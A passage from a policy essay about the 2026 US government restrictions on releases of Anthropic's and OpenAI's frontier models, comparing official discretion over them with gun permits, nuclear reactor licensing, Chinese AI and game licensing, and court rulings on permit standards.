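Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on June 15, and the two sides then talked almost daily. Officials told the company they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their security concerns. Amodei mostly stayed out of the talks, which reduced friction, according to people who spoke to Wingrove and Metz. Tom Brown, another co-founder, met Lutnick instead.

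In a second letter, on June 26, Lutnick exempted the use of Mythos 5 by organizations on an attached list, Annex A, and by their foreign employees. Anthropic's foreign employees could also use it again. Bove reported that the list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. About 200 firms had access to Mythos through Anthropic's own program earlier that month, so the government's list was probably shorter, though the two counts may not cover the same kinds of organizations.

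Lutnick wrote that there had been "significant progress" and that "appropriate safeguards" were in place, but he did not describe them. He reserved "the right to reevaluate and adjust the scope of license requirements" and could change the list at any time. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, remained under the original restriction. Allowing Mythos 5 first makes some sense, since it was going to a few known organizations and Fable 5 to anyone with an account.

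The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

Anthropic also promised to give the government expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It promised to lend staff and computing power for government testing, and to share its reports on misuse before publishing them. Some of this continued earlier work, and it is not clear which promises, if any, were a condition of lifting the controls.

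After the controls ended, Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with the government to extend Mythos 5 to more of its domestic and international partners. The government apparently kept some say over who could use the model even though it no longer required a license.

### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked the company to offer the model first to a small set of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

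OpenAI agreed, and the preview began on June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic. In a blog post quoted by Fortune (2026), the company said it was acting at the government's request and did not want such a process to become the "long-term default." It described the partners as a group "whose participation has been shared with the government," which may mean only that OpenAI had told officials their names. According to teiss' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT-5.6*, Sam Altman said extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

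CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, then ran more tests, and OpenAI kept engineers in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told reporters that the administration had given the company permission to proceed, and OpenAI announced a public launch for July 9.

A White House official rejected that description in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies." This was probably true of GPT-5.6 as a matter of law, because no known order prevented OpenAI from releasing it. But OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor's best models off the market, reportedly after that competitor resisted a voluntary request. OpenAI could reasonably have suspected that it would receive a similar letter if it refused.

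### The framework nobody published

On August 3 the White House announced that agencies had met the June order's 60-day deadline for designing the voluntary framework. Officials would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

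There is a good argument for keeping the cyber tests and the threshold for covered models classified. Hostile governments could learn from a published test which skills American officials worry about most, and developers could train their models to score just below a published threshold. The argument doesn't apply to the framework itself, which was supposed to cover matters like confidentiality, protection of trade secrets and the choice of trusted partners. The order did not classify the framework, but a White House official said that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone."

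The day after the announcement, the White House reviewed the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House still had no plans to publish it. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026), the companies at the meeting accepted the arrangement, but smaller AI labs were unhappy with the secrecy.

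A company needs to know early whether the rules will cover its model, because it may have to plan for a month of government access and a further stage with selected partners. Three large developers helped shape the rules and can plan around them, but a startup without contacts in Washington may not learn how the process works until it has a model ready to sell.

### The September joint commitment

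On September 29 Trump hosted AI executives at the White House, after a serious cyber incident involving OpenAI's models increased public pressure for stronger safeguards. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities." They agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and behavior, bring in outside auditors, and have a board committee at each company review reports on the company's internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

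The commitment has no announced enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026). He continued to oppose federal legislation. Londono's essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), describes the commitment as in many ways a positive step that leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

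It is unclear what happens when the companies and the government disagree. According to the published descriptions, the commitment does not require government approval for a release. But it is not a law, and it leaves the Commerce Secretary's export powers in place. Officials could still try the method they used in June if a signatory released a model that worried them.

### Who decided, and how

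The table sets out what is publicly known about each step.

| Step | Who decided | Standard | Speed | Reasons given | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designation as a covered model | NSA director | Classified threshold of cyber skill | No deadline in the order | Shared with developers "as appropriate" | None in the order |
| June 12 letter to Anthropic | Commerce Secretary | "Unacceptable risk" of diversion to foreign military intelligence | Three days after release; about 90 minutes' notice | Legal provisions, but no facts | None reported; Anthropic could apply for a license |
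| June 26 exemption for Mythos 5 | Commerce Secretary | "Appropriate safeguards" | 14 days after the first letter | "Significant progress" | None reported |
| June 30 end of controls | Commerce Department | Not published | 18 days after the first letter | General statement that Fable was aligned with US interests | Not applicable |
| GPT-5.6 preview | Two White House offices asked; OpenAI agreed | Not published | 13 days from preview to public launch | Security concerns | None, since it was formally a request |
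| August framework | Federal agencies | Not published | Up to 30 days of early access | Not published | Not known |
| September commitment | The companies | Broad principles for controls and audits | No announced deadline | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The decisions were fast, especially compared with the year-long waits for gun permits in Los Angeles County. But Anthropic had to negotiate without a published standard, so it could not know in advance what would satisfy Lutnick. That gave it a reason to offer more than the law could require.

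### The government's security case

The administration feared that hostile actors would get around Fable 5's safeguards and use the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic's own statements support this fear. The company wrote that Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 had the same abilities behind its safeguards, and Anthropic said it was available to hundreds of millions of people.

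The need to act quickly is also a reasonable argument for a shutdown. A technique for getting around safeguards can spread online within hours, and an attacker who has used a model to find a serious flaw still knows about the flaw after the company shuts off access. If a shutdown turns out to be unnecessary, users lose some weeks of access. An official who saw even a modest chance of a major attack could sensibly order the shutdown first and examine the evidence afterward. Even Mayer Brown's lawyers, who doubted much of the legal reasoning, accepted that the models' reported abilities gave the department some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services.

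The administration's later choices were also consistent with a concern about security. When it first relaxed the controls, it restored access to Mythos 5 for organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. It asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, which both OpenAI and the administration considered about as capable as Mythos 5.

The main weakness in the case for the shutdown is the evidence that prompted it. Anthropic tested several less capable models and found that they could identify the same software flaws Fable 5 had identified in the Amazon report. Some of those models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were already on the market. The shutdown deprived defenders of a useful tool and, if Anthropic is right, left attackers able to get the same help elsewhere.

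Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion. It also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, but this is Anthropic's account of what government scientists thought. Officials may have worried that the technique would lead to more dangerous ones, or they may have had classified evidence. They have given only a general statement of concern, so outsiders can't weigh their reasons against Anthropic's detailed argument.

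### Was this licensing in all but name?

Critics thought the administration was running a licensing system while denying it. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, called the use of export controls against Anthropic unprecedented. Just Security's analysis warned that one-off, private directives would leave the industry and the public uninformed about the threat.

Lutnick's letter explicitly required Anthropic to have "an individually-validated license," and releasing the models to foreigners without one could have been a crime. The license existed on paper, much like California's open-carry license, but Anthropic got its models back through an exemption and then a withdrawal. Nobody has reported that Anthropic applied for a license or that the department issued it one.

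OpenAI's case is less clear. A request amounts to a licensing requirement only if the company can't safely refuse, and OpenAI did not test this. The strongest evidence that it felt compelled is that it went along with the arrangement despite saying publicly that it disliked it. But a company might also accept a two-week delay to stay on good terms with a large potential customer, or because it shared some of the government's concerns. The White House's statement that no permission was required accurately describes the form of the request, but it is little evidence of what would have happened if OpenAI had refused.

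The system was not a de facto prohibition. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days. Mythos 5 was unavailable for about two weeks, at least to the organizations on the government's list. GPT-5.6 was limited to selected partners for 13 days. All of these restrictions ended in release and were shorter than the 45 days a provisional order could last under the FRONTIER Act.

This record is too short to show how the government would treat a typical model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were part of the same dispute, so there are really only two cases. If officials permanently refused a third of the models they looked at, they would still approve two in a row about 44 percent of the time. (The calculation treats the two decisions as independent, which is generous, since the same administration made both within two weeks.)

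### The suspicion of retaliation

Anthropic was in a dispute with the government before it released Fable 5. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. After contract talks broke down, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk in February or March 2026 (accounts differ) and began looking for other AI providers. Anthropic sued in Washington and California.

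The courts have not agreed about the designation. At a hearing, a federal judge in California seemed unconvinced that the designation reflected a credible threat rather than punishment for criticizing the administration (Law360, *Judge Wary Of DOD Excuse For Anthropic Security Risk Label*). By late September, a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington had ruled that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security to exclude Claude (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, arguing that companies would otherwise risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

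None of these rulings or hearings concerned the export controls, which came from a different department. Still, Just Security noted that nobody had explained why Commerce singled out Anthropic's models, and that this led some people to suspect the company was a target. The suspicion grew because the order was broad and came after Anthropic had reportedly resisted a voluntary withdrawal.

Several facts suggest that the administration's main aim was not to hurt Anthropic. The controls followed a report from researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service and so stood to lose some business from a shutdown. The government lifted the controls after 18 days, while the Pentagon dispute was still in court. It could have kept the models offline through the summer, when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares.

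OpenAI is the best available comparison because it had a similarly capable model and no comparable feud with the Pentagon. It received a request before release, while Anthropic received an order with criminal penalties and had to withdraw models that people were already using. Anthropic appears to have been treated worse, but an official with no grudge might also have treated the two companies differently. Researchers had reported a specific weakness in Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic had reportedly refused to act voluntarily, while OpenAI agreed.

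The government didn't apply a stated test to both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, which makes it harder to tell whether it acted out of retaliation or caution. Auditors in Los Angeles could compare similar gun-license applications from the sheriff's files, but there are no public files for the two models. A judge might be able to tell from the Commerce Department's internal messages, but the only known lawsuit over the controls ended before a judge saw them.

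### What remains secret

It is unclear whether officials have delayed or refused any model since GPT-5.6. The framework took effect in private, and it was meant to include nondisclosure rules for the government's early access to models. Those rules give companies the trade secret protection they want, but they could also make it harder to learn that a company had postponed a release because officials objected.

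Such a delay could look like an ordinary business decision from outside. Suppose the NSA director tells a developer that its new model is covered, and officials then express concern about the model's cyber skills. The developer spends two more months on safeguards, or releases a weaker version. The officials haven't refused anything, and the company may prefer not to mention the conversation because customers and investors would worry about the next model.

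The NSA director may instead have designated very few models, or none, and officials may have raised no objections. In that case the framework could be as voluntary as the White House says, and June would have been an exception from a time when the government had no process. The public evidence fits this account about as well as the more worrying one.

The White House does not appear to have published how many AI models developers submitted, how many the NSA director designated as covered, or how long the government kept each one. These figures would narrow the possibilities without revealing anything about the classified tests. Hawaii published similar counts each year for gun licenses.

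## What pushes discretion toward refusal, favoritism or easy approval

Hawaii's police chiefs used their discretion to refuse almost every private applicant, the Los Angeles sheriff used his to favor judges and prosecutors, and Milford's police chief licensed people freely. The wording of the law explains only part of the difference. Much of the rest depends on who applies, who complains and the consequences of a mistake. A federal office that licensed AI models would differ from a sheriff in most of these respects.

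### A few powerful applicants

A carry applicant deals with the sheriff once every few years, but a frontier developer would return with a new model every few months, so the developer and the licensing official would have many chances to reward or punish each other. The official might slow a company's next release after its chief executive criticized the president. The company might complain to Congress or hint at a future job for the official. These repeated dealings make blanket refusal less likely than it was with gun permits, and private bargains more likely.

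Favoritism would also be harder to prove. Suppose five developers each submit four models a year, and officials refuse two of the twenty. Both refusals could fall on the same company because of a grudge, but that would also happen by chance about 16 percent of the time. The auditors in Los Angeles could draw a random sample of files, while an auditor of AI licenses would have only twenty files in all, each about a different model.

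The number of applicants depends on where the law sets its threshold. In China, where the rules also cover ordinary chatbots, founders set up 55,000 generative AI companies in the first half of 2026, according to MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026*. An American law that covered small developers would create many applicants with no more influence over the licensing agency than a shopkeeper has over a sheriff.

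### Who feels a refusal

Usually only the applicant and his family notice when a sheriff refuses a carry permit. Blocking a popular AI model hurts its developer and investors, its users, and the companies that build products on it. Federal agencies may want the model too, and some were among the first organizations to get Mythos 5 back. All of this raises *b*, how much the official loses by refusing a harmless applicant, and pushes toward approval.

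But users complain only about losing something they have already tried. Before a release, nobody outside the developer and its testers depends on the model, and the developer may keep quiet about an official's objection. So *b* is probably much lower before a release than after. A cautious official has good reason to raise doubts early and in private, when a refusal would cause the least trouble.

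### How well officials can measure the risk

Sheriffs can learn from many past permit holders. Hawaii's few revocations in 2025, for instance, give a rough idea of how often granting a license turns out to be a mistake. Regulators have no comparable rate for frontier models, because there have been few of them and each new one can do things the last one couldn't.

Officials can run thousands of tests on a model before they decide, which no sheriff can do with a permit applicant. Testing works best when the product has a narrow purpose. By May 2024 the Food and Drug Administration had approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a report that favors approval rules for frontier models. A reviewer can compare a device's reading of a scan with the patient's actual diagnosis. For most possible uses of a general-purpose model, reviewers have no such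 correct answer to check against.

Uncertainty about a risk makes any decision easier to defend, including the one that suits the official. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has worked with this problem for half a century. Experts disagree about whether very low doses of radiation do any harm (Longstreth, Saunders et al., *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, 2026). The NRC assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to exposure and that no dose is entirely safe, so it requires plant operators to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable."

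A requirement to make risk as low as reasonably achievable has no fixed endpoint. However low the risk already is, an inspector can ask whether reducing it further would be reasonable, and the operator can answer that it would cost too much. An AI law with this requirement would start the same argument about every model.

### When the mistake is to approve

In the earlier carry-permit example, the official refused although approval would have done more good than harm. With different numbers in the same model, the official would approve a permit that does more harm than good.

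Suppose an AI model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster in which the public would lose 100,000,000. The official would still lose 1,000,000, as in the first example, because they can lose their career only once, even if the disaster is a hundred times worse. The official would lose 5,000 by refusing, because the developer has lobbyists and the users would be angry.

| | Carry permit | AI model |
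|---|---|---|
| Chance of serious harm (*q*) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Official's loss if it happens (*L*) | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Official's cost of refusing a harmless applicant (*b*) | 10 | 5,000 |
| Official's expected loss from approving | 100 | 1,000 |
| Official's expected loss from refusing | About 10 | 4,995 |
| **Official's choice** | Refuse | Approve |
| Expected harm to the public | 100 | 100,000 |
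| Benefit of approval | 500 | 20,000 |
| **Better choice for the public** | Approve | Refuse |

The official approves the AI model, and the public is worse off by 80,000 on average. In this example the official would accept any risk up to about 1 in 200, but the public would be better off refusing anything riskier than 1 in 5,000.

The numbers are invented, and a model that brought large medical advances could easily be worth more than 20,000 on this scale. The AI official's mistake is also easier to correct than the sheriff's. If the AI official gave the public's net loss a tenth of the weight of a personal loss, he would refuse, because he would then count approval as a net loss of 9,000. To approve, the sheriff would have to give the applicant's and public's interests almost a quarter of the weight of his own. But the AI official first has to believe that the disaster is possible, and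 nobody can point to an earlier one.

An official who normally approves can also abruptly start refusing. If a worrying report raises the estimated chance of disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the expected loss from approving rises to 10,000, about twice the loss from refusing. Howard Lutnick's sudden letter to Anthropic is consistent with this explanation, but also with other motives.

### Releases that can't be undone

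A sheriff can revoke a permit, and a developer can switch off a model it hosts, but nobody can recall weights the public has downloaded.

This can change which decision is right. Suppose the expected harm of 100,000 would build up evenly over two years, but officials would notice the problem after a month and the developer could then switch the model off. The expected harm would fall to about 4,200, well below the benefit of 20,000. The public would therefore gain if the developer released the model through a chatbot, but lose if it published the weights. This calculation fails if most of the harm could come from one attack on the first day, as officials feared in June 2026.

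Officials are also more willing to approve something if they can reverse the decision later, but reversing it may be hard. Nuclear regulators traditionally grant one permit to build a reactor and a separate license to run it. By the time they rule on the license, the company has spent billions of dollars, and a refusal would leave it with an idle plant. An AI licensing office that ruled only on releases would face this pressure from the start, because developers pay for training before they have a model to submit.

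### A constitutional right

The Second Amendment eventually gave carry applicants a legal remedy when officials refused them. George Young waited more than a decade for Hawaii's law to change, but he could start his case without a lawyer or a legislator's support.

AI developers have a less certain claim under the First Amendment, and judges would test it differently. The Supreme Court's test for gun laws doesn't let judges weigh the lives a law might save. In free-speech cases, judges usually ask how important the government's purpose is and whether the restriction goes further than necessary. A well-founded refusal to license a dangerous model would therefore have a better chance of surviving in court than the need standard for gun permits did.

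Applicants without a constitutional claim depend more on politics. Large AI companies can handle this dependence because the president invites their executives to the White House. Small applicants whom nobody consults have the most to gain from an enforceable right.

### Foreign rivals

An official who delays an American AI model will hear that Chinese developers are catching up, which adds to *b*. An official who refuses someone a carry permit in Los Angeles doesn't face this pressure, because no other country gains from the refusal.

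How strong that argument is depends on how long the delay is. If the nearest foreign rival is six months behind, a three-week review uses up about a ninth of the lead. The loss doesn't accumulate from one model to the next if the developer keeps working while officials review the finished one. A year-long queue like the one in Los Angeles would use up the whole lead.

Rivalry with other countries can also push officials toward refusal. The Commerce Department's June controls were meant to keep Anthropic's models from foreign military intelligence services, but they also cut off Americans. An official may want American companies to release models quickly and also want to keep foreigners from using them, which is difficult when one website serves the whole world.

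### China's register of AI services

Officials can have wide discretion and still approve a great deal, as in China. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, requires generative AI services with "public opinion attributes" or "social mobilisation capabilities" to complete a filing or registration, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). Almost any chatbot that discusses the news could fit that description. Filing can also involve much more than a formality. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a legal overview of China's AI rules, describes a security assessment alongside the filing for recommendation algorithms that can influence public opinion.

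The regulator completed filings for 446 services in 2025, bringing the total to 748, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By October 31, 2026, the total was 1,245, according to 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The average number of filings completed each month rose from 37 in 2025 to about 50 in 2026. Local offices had registered another 955 applications built on models already on the national list.

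The announcement counts only completed filings, so it doesn't show how many developers the regulator turned away or kept waiting. Even a high approval rate would be weak evidence of how tightly the government controls AI, because developers can adapt their models before they apply. China's 2023 rules require generated content to uphold "core socialist values," and a developer that wants approval can train its model to avoid forbidden subjects. The figures may therefore leave out the rule's strongest effect, just as gun permit approval rates leave out people who never apply.

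Approving a service is also less risky for Chinese officials because they keep control over it afterward. In the first stage of a 2026 campaign, they took action against more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm 植德律师事务所. That is about eleven times the number of services with a national filing, though many of the products may have been small applications that never needed one.

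This is good evidence that vague standards don't always lead to a ban, but weaker evidence about how an American office would treat frontier models. Most of the 1,245 services are nowhere near the frontier, and the Chinese rules mainly address what a model tells people, not whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

### China's freezes on video games

A company needs a license to publish a video game in China, and the government has twice stopped issuing them. The first freeze lasted ten months in 2018, according to The Edge Singapore. It coincided with a reorganization of the regulators, so bureaucratic confusion may explain part of it.

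The second freeze is harder to attribute to confusion. In 2021 a state-backed newspaper accused the industry of selling "spiritual opium," and regulators summoned the largest publishers and told them to care less about profit. Hong Kong Free Press' *Chinese tech giant Tencent granted first video game licence in 18 months* (2022) reported that the government approved no new games for nine months, until April 2022.

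| Period | Games approved |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 2,095 |
| 2022 | 512 |
| 2023, January–November | 873 |
| 2024 | About 1,400 |
| 2025 | 1,771 |
| 2026, January–November | 1,978 |

The figures for 2018, 2024 and 2025 come from Outlook Respawn, and those for 2022 and 2023 from Cao, in *China approves 87 new video games*. The 2026 total is the sum of the count through August in 东方财富网's *8月215款游戏版号获批 年内累计发放1362个版号* (2026) and the monthly counts for September (证券时报, *9月209款游戏获版号 今年前三季度发放版号近1600个*), October (韦, 2026, *今年10月共下发195款游戏版号*) and November (李, 2026, *11月份205款国产游戏获批；米哈游《原神》私服侵权案二审维持原判，4人被判赔230万元*). Approvals are running about 22 percent ahead of the 1,624 that TechNode's *China approves 184 online games in November* (2025) counted over the same eleven months of 2025.

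The table shows the most approvals in 2018, which was also the year with the longer freeze. Officials must have granted nearly all of that year's 2,095 licenses in the couple of months when the system was working. Judged by these totals alone, 2018 would look like the most permissive of the six years.

Even Tencent, the world's largest game company, went 18 months without a license. When approvals resumed in April 2022, other companies got licenses, but Tencent had to wait until November. The freeze was part of a campaign against big technology companies, so Tencent's power may have made it more of a target. A frontier AI developer in a quarrel with its government could be in the same position.

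China's government encouraged AI during the years the register covers, but in 2021 it regarded games as a danger to children. Publishers had no realistic prospect of a court order, and limiting new games did not risk letting a foreign rival overtake China, so officials risked very little by refusing. Approvals recovered after political attitudes changed, even though the same kind of license was still required.

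### Why the United States stopped building reactors

Reactor licensing is the usual American example of a regulator stifling an industry. Between 1954 and 1978, the government authorized 133 reactors that companies later completed. Of those it authorized after 1978, only two had entered commercial operation by May 2025, according to Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025). In the order, President Trump blamed the NRC for trying to protect Americans from "the most remote risks."

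The timing fits that explanation only partly. Longstreth and colleagues write that utilities placed their last reactor orders of that era in 1978, and that orders had been slowing before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979 led the NRC to tighten its rules. By 2010 utilities had submitted 18 applications for 28 new reactors. Then a recession weakened demand for electricity, and cheap shale gas made gas-fired plants a safer investment.

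What companies did with their licenses is better evidence. In 2012 the NRC licensed two reactors at Vogtle in Georgia and two at the Summer plant in South Carolina, according to the NEED Project's *Licenses to Build Nuclear Reactors*. *New reactor licensing of U.S. commercial power reactors*, a page by the antinuclear group Beyond Nuclear, says the owners of the Summer reactors abandoned them after spending nearly $10 billion. The NRC counts six terminated combined licenses, which allow a company to build and run a reactor. The agency separately lists six projects, including Calvert Cliffs and Nine Mile Point, whose developers asked to withdraw their applications.

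If the regulator had been the main obstacle, the companies it licensed would have built their reactors. The Congressional Research Service (2018) expected the remaining projects to depend largely on whether they could compete with natural gas and renewable energy. In Hawaii, by contrast, thousands of people got carry licenses as soon as the law allowed it.

Regulators still deserve some of the blame, because their decisions affect what a reactor costs. The average wait for a construction license rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970, by which time the government's caseload had grown sixfold but its staff had grown only by half. At the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania, the first reactor got its operating license six years after its construction permit. The second got its permit in 1974 and took thirteen years, as requirements changed after Three Mile Island. The NRC also charges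 applicants by the hour, so a slow review costs them more. The regulator may have put off some utilities that seemed to have lost interest in reactors, much as fees and waits put off applicants for gun permits.

Nobody has cleanly separated the effect of regulation from that of market conditions. Regulation probably mattered most in the 1970s and 1980s, when requirements changed during construction, and gas prices and weak demand mattered more after 2008.

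### Reactor regulators under pressure to approve

The government has also erred toward approval. Until 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and licensed it. In 1956 its chairman agreed to attend the groundbreaking for Fermi 1, an experimental reactor near Detroit, before the commission had finished its review. The commission then granted the permit, although its safety advisers had found "insufficient information" to conclude that the reactor could run safely. Part of the fuel later melted, without releasing radiation. Congress gave licensing to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission partly because the old commission's two roles conflicted.

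Recent reforms have again discouraged the NRC from refusing licenses. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required it to regulate in a way that "does not unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy. Trump's 2025 order required the NRC to make a final decision on a new reactor within 18 months and to consider the economic and security benefits of nuclear power as well as safety.

The NRC issued three construction permits for advanced reactors in 2026. The first, in March, was for TerraPower's Wyoming plant, after a review that took 18 months instead of the planned 27, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), which supports nuclear power. The second, in September, was for the Tennessee Valley Authority's Clinch River project (World Nuclear News, *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US*, 2026). That review took 14 months, according to the NRC (2026). The third, in November, was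 for four small reactors at a Dow chemical site in Texas.

Shorter reviews could mean less wasted time or less care. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Rushed Approval of Bill Gates' Experimental Wyoming Nuclear Reactor* (2025) attributed the early completion of TerraPower's safety evaluation to political pressure from Congress and the White House. ProPublica reported that Trump had fired a commissioner who spoke up for the NRC's independence. It also reported that more than 400 employees had left the agency while about 60 had joined. Seth Cohen, an Energy Department lawyer, told colleagues to assume the NRC would "do whatever we tell the NRC to do." Some staff said they were afraid to disagree.

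Josh Freed of Third Way, which supports more nuclear power, took a kinder view in the American Nuclear Society's *The deadline arrives*. He wrote that all five commissioners had put safety first while defending an understaffed agency. The faster reviews also continued work begun under earlier laws with support from both parties. But a regulator who can lose their job for refusing an application, and has fewer experts to check it, is in much the same position as the AI official in the model.

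The permits don't yet prove that the reforms have revived the industry. According to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026), Dow had not decided whether to build its Texas plant and would need a separate license to run it. If Dow goes ahead, the reactors would start early in the next decade. By then many of the officials who approved the permit will have left, so *L* may have little influence on them. By contrast, an unsafe AI model could do harm within days of its release, while the person who approved it is still in office to take the blame.

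## Rules that keep discretion neutral

A legislature can do little about an official's fear of blame, but it can make refusing harder by listing the grounds for refusal, setting a deadline, or requiring the official to justify the refusal to a judge. American courts have developed the most detailed rules of this kind for permits to march, show films and sell newspapers on the street, because an official who dislikes what an applicant has to say has an obvious motive to refuse.

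### A march in Birmingham

In April 1963, Fred Shuttlesworth, a Black minister, wanted to hold civil rights demonstrations in Birmingham, Alabama. The city commission could refuse a permit if it thought "public welfare, peace, safety, health, decency, good order, morals or convenience" required the refusal. When Shuttlesworth's representative asked for a permit, Commissioner Connor told her, "I will picket you over to the City Jail." On Good Friday, 52 people walked four blocks in an orderly column, mostly on the sidewalk, and the police arrested them.

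In *Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a law requiring a license for free expression must give officials "narrow, objective, and definite standards." Justice Clarence Thomas used the same words in 2022 to describe the standards in acceptable gun permit laws.

Birmingham's ordinance listed eight grounds for refusing a permit. But one was "convenience," which a commissioner could cite against any march he disliked, so the list didn't limit his power to refuse. A listed ground limits an official only if someone else could check the facts and find that it doesn't apply.

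Alabama's supreme court tried to save the ordinance by reading it as a neutral traffic rule, but it did so more than four years after the march. The U.S. Supreme Court would not apply that reading to officials who had plainly acted on the broader one. Hawaii's attorney general explained the state's open-carry test 57 years after the legislature wrote it, which was also too late for anyone who had already applied.

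Justice John Marshall Harlan agreed with the result for a different reason. Neither the city nor the state courts had a deadline for deciding, so Shuttlesworth had almost no chance of a useful answer before Good Friday. Connor could have stopped the march by doing nothing, even if the ordinance had perfectly defined the grounds for refusing a permit.

### Making the censor go to court

Maryland once required theaters to submit every film except newsreels to a board of censors. A Baltimore exhibitor named Freedman showed *Revenge at Daybreak* without submitting it. The state conceded that the board would have approved the film, but convicted him anyway. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction and set three conditions for film licensing:

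- the censor has to prove that the Constitution doesn't protect the film;
- within a short, fixed period, the censor has to issue a license or go to court;
- the court has to reach a final decision promptly.

The second condition makes refusing a permit more burdensome for the official. In the earlier example, granting a permit left the sheriff worse off by 100 on average, and refusing by about 10. If he also had to prepare evidence and risk a public defeat in court for every refusal, and that burden exceeded about 90, he would grant the permit. But the rule helps only where needless refusals are the main problem. It would make matters worse with the AI official who already approved too readily.

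Maryland's highest court had overturned the film board in every reported case. But Justice William Brennan, who wrote the opinion, cited only three, and distributors had presumably appealed the refusals they thought weakest. The delays matter more. In the one case with known dates, the first court ruling took four months and the final one six. Brennan pointed out that a theater might not care enough about a single film to fight that long, and that the distributor could show it in another state instead. The board's refusals could therefore be final in practice even if they were wrong.

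Brennan did not say how short the period had to be. Three years later, in *Teitel Film Corp. v. Cusack*, the Supreme Court rejected a procedure that allowed 50 to 57 days before the censor went to court. Brennan did suggest fitting the limits to the industry. A distributor could submit a film well before its opening date and still open on time. An AI developer could try submitting a nearly finished model early, but if it then changed the model or its safeguards, officials would have tested a different product from the one it released.

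Officials can avoid the procedure by asking instead of ordering. When the White House asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, the company had no refusal it could challenge.

### The mayor and the newspaper boxes

Publishers in Lakewood, Ohio, needed a yearly permit from the mayor to put newspaper boxes on public property. The mayor had to state reasons for refusing, and a publisher could appeal to the city council and then to a court. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988), the Supreme Court still struck down the mayor's discretion by four votes to three. The mayor could meet the duty to give reasons just by writing that a permit was "not in the public interest," and a judge would have had no standard for testing that claim.

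Brennan, again writing for the majority, described two harms that don't depend on proof of abuse. A newspaper that needs a permit every year might soften its criticism of the mayor, and no court can review an editorial the paper decided not to print. Without standards, judges also struggle to tell an honest refusal from a vindictive one, because the mayor can think of a respectable reason later. AI developers would have the same reason for caution if they needed a license for each new model.

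The dissenters thought a city could probably ban newspaper boxes entirely, so they worried less about permits for them. Brennan answered that a total ban treats the mayor's supporters and critics alike, while a discretionary permit lets the mayor choose between them. A ban can therefore be more neutral than a permit system that restricts less. A pause on every AI model above some threshold would stop more releases than a licensing office would, but it would give officials fewer chances to favor a company.

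Justice Byron White, dissenting, noted that courts normally tolerate discretion in licensing. In 1905 the Supreme Court had upheld a conviction for selling milk in New York City without a permit, although a board could grant or withhold permits as it saw fit. The justices presumed that officials would act properly until someone showed otherwise, so a milk seller who feared an unfair refusal had to apply and see whether the board refused.

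### Thirteen grounds in Chicago

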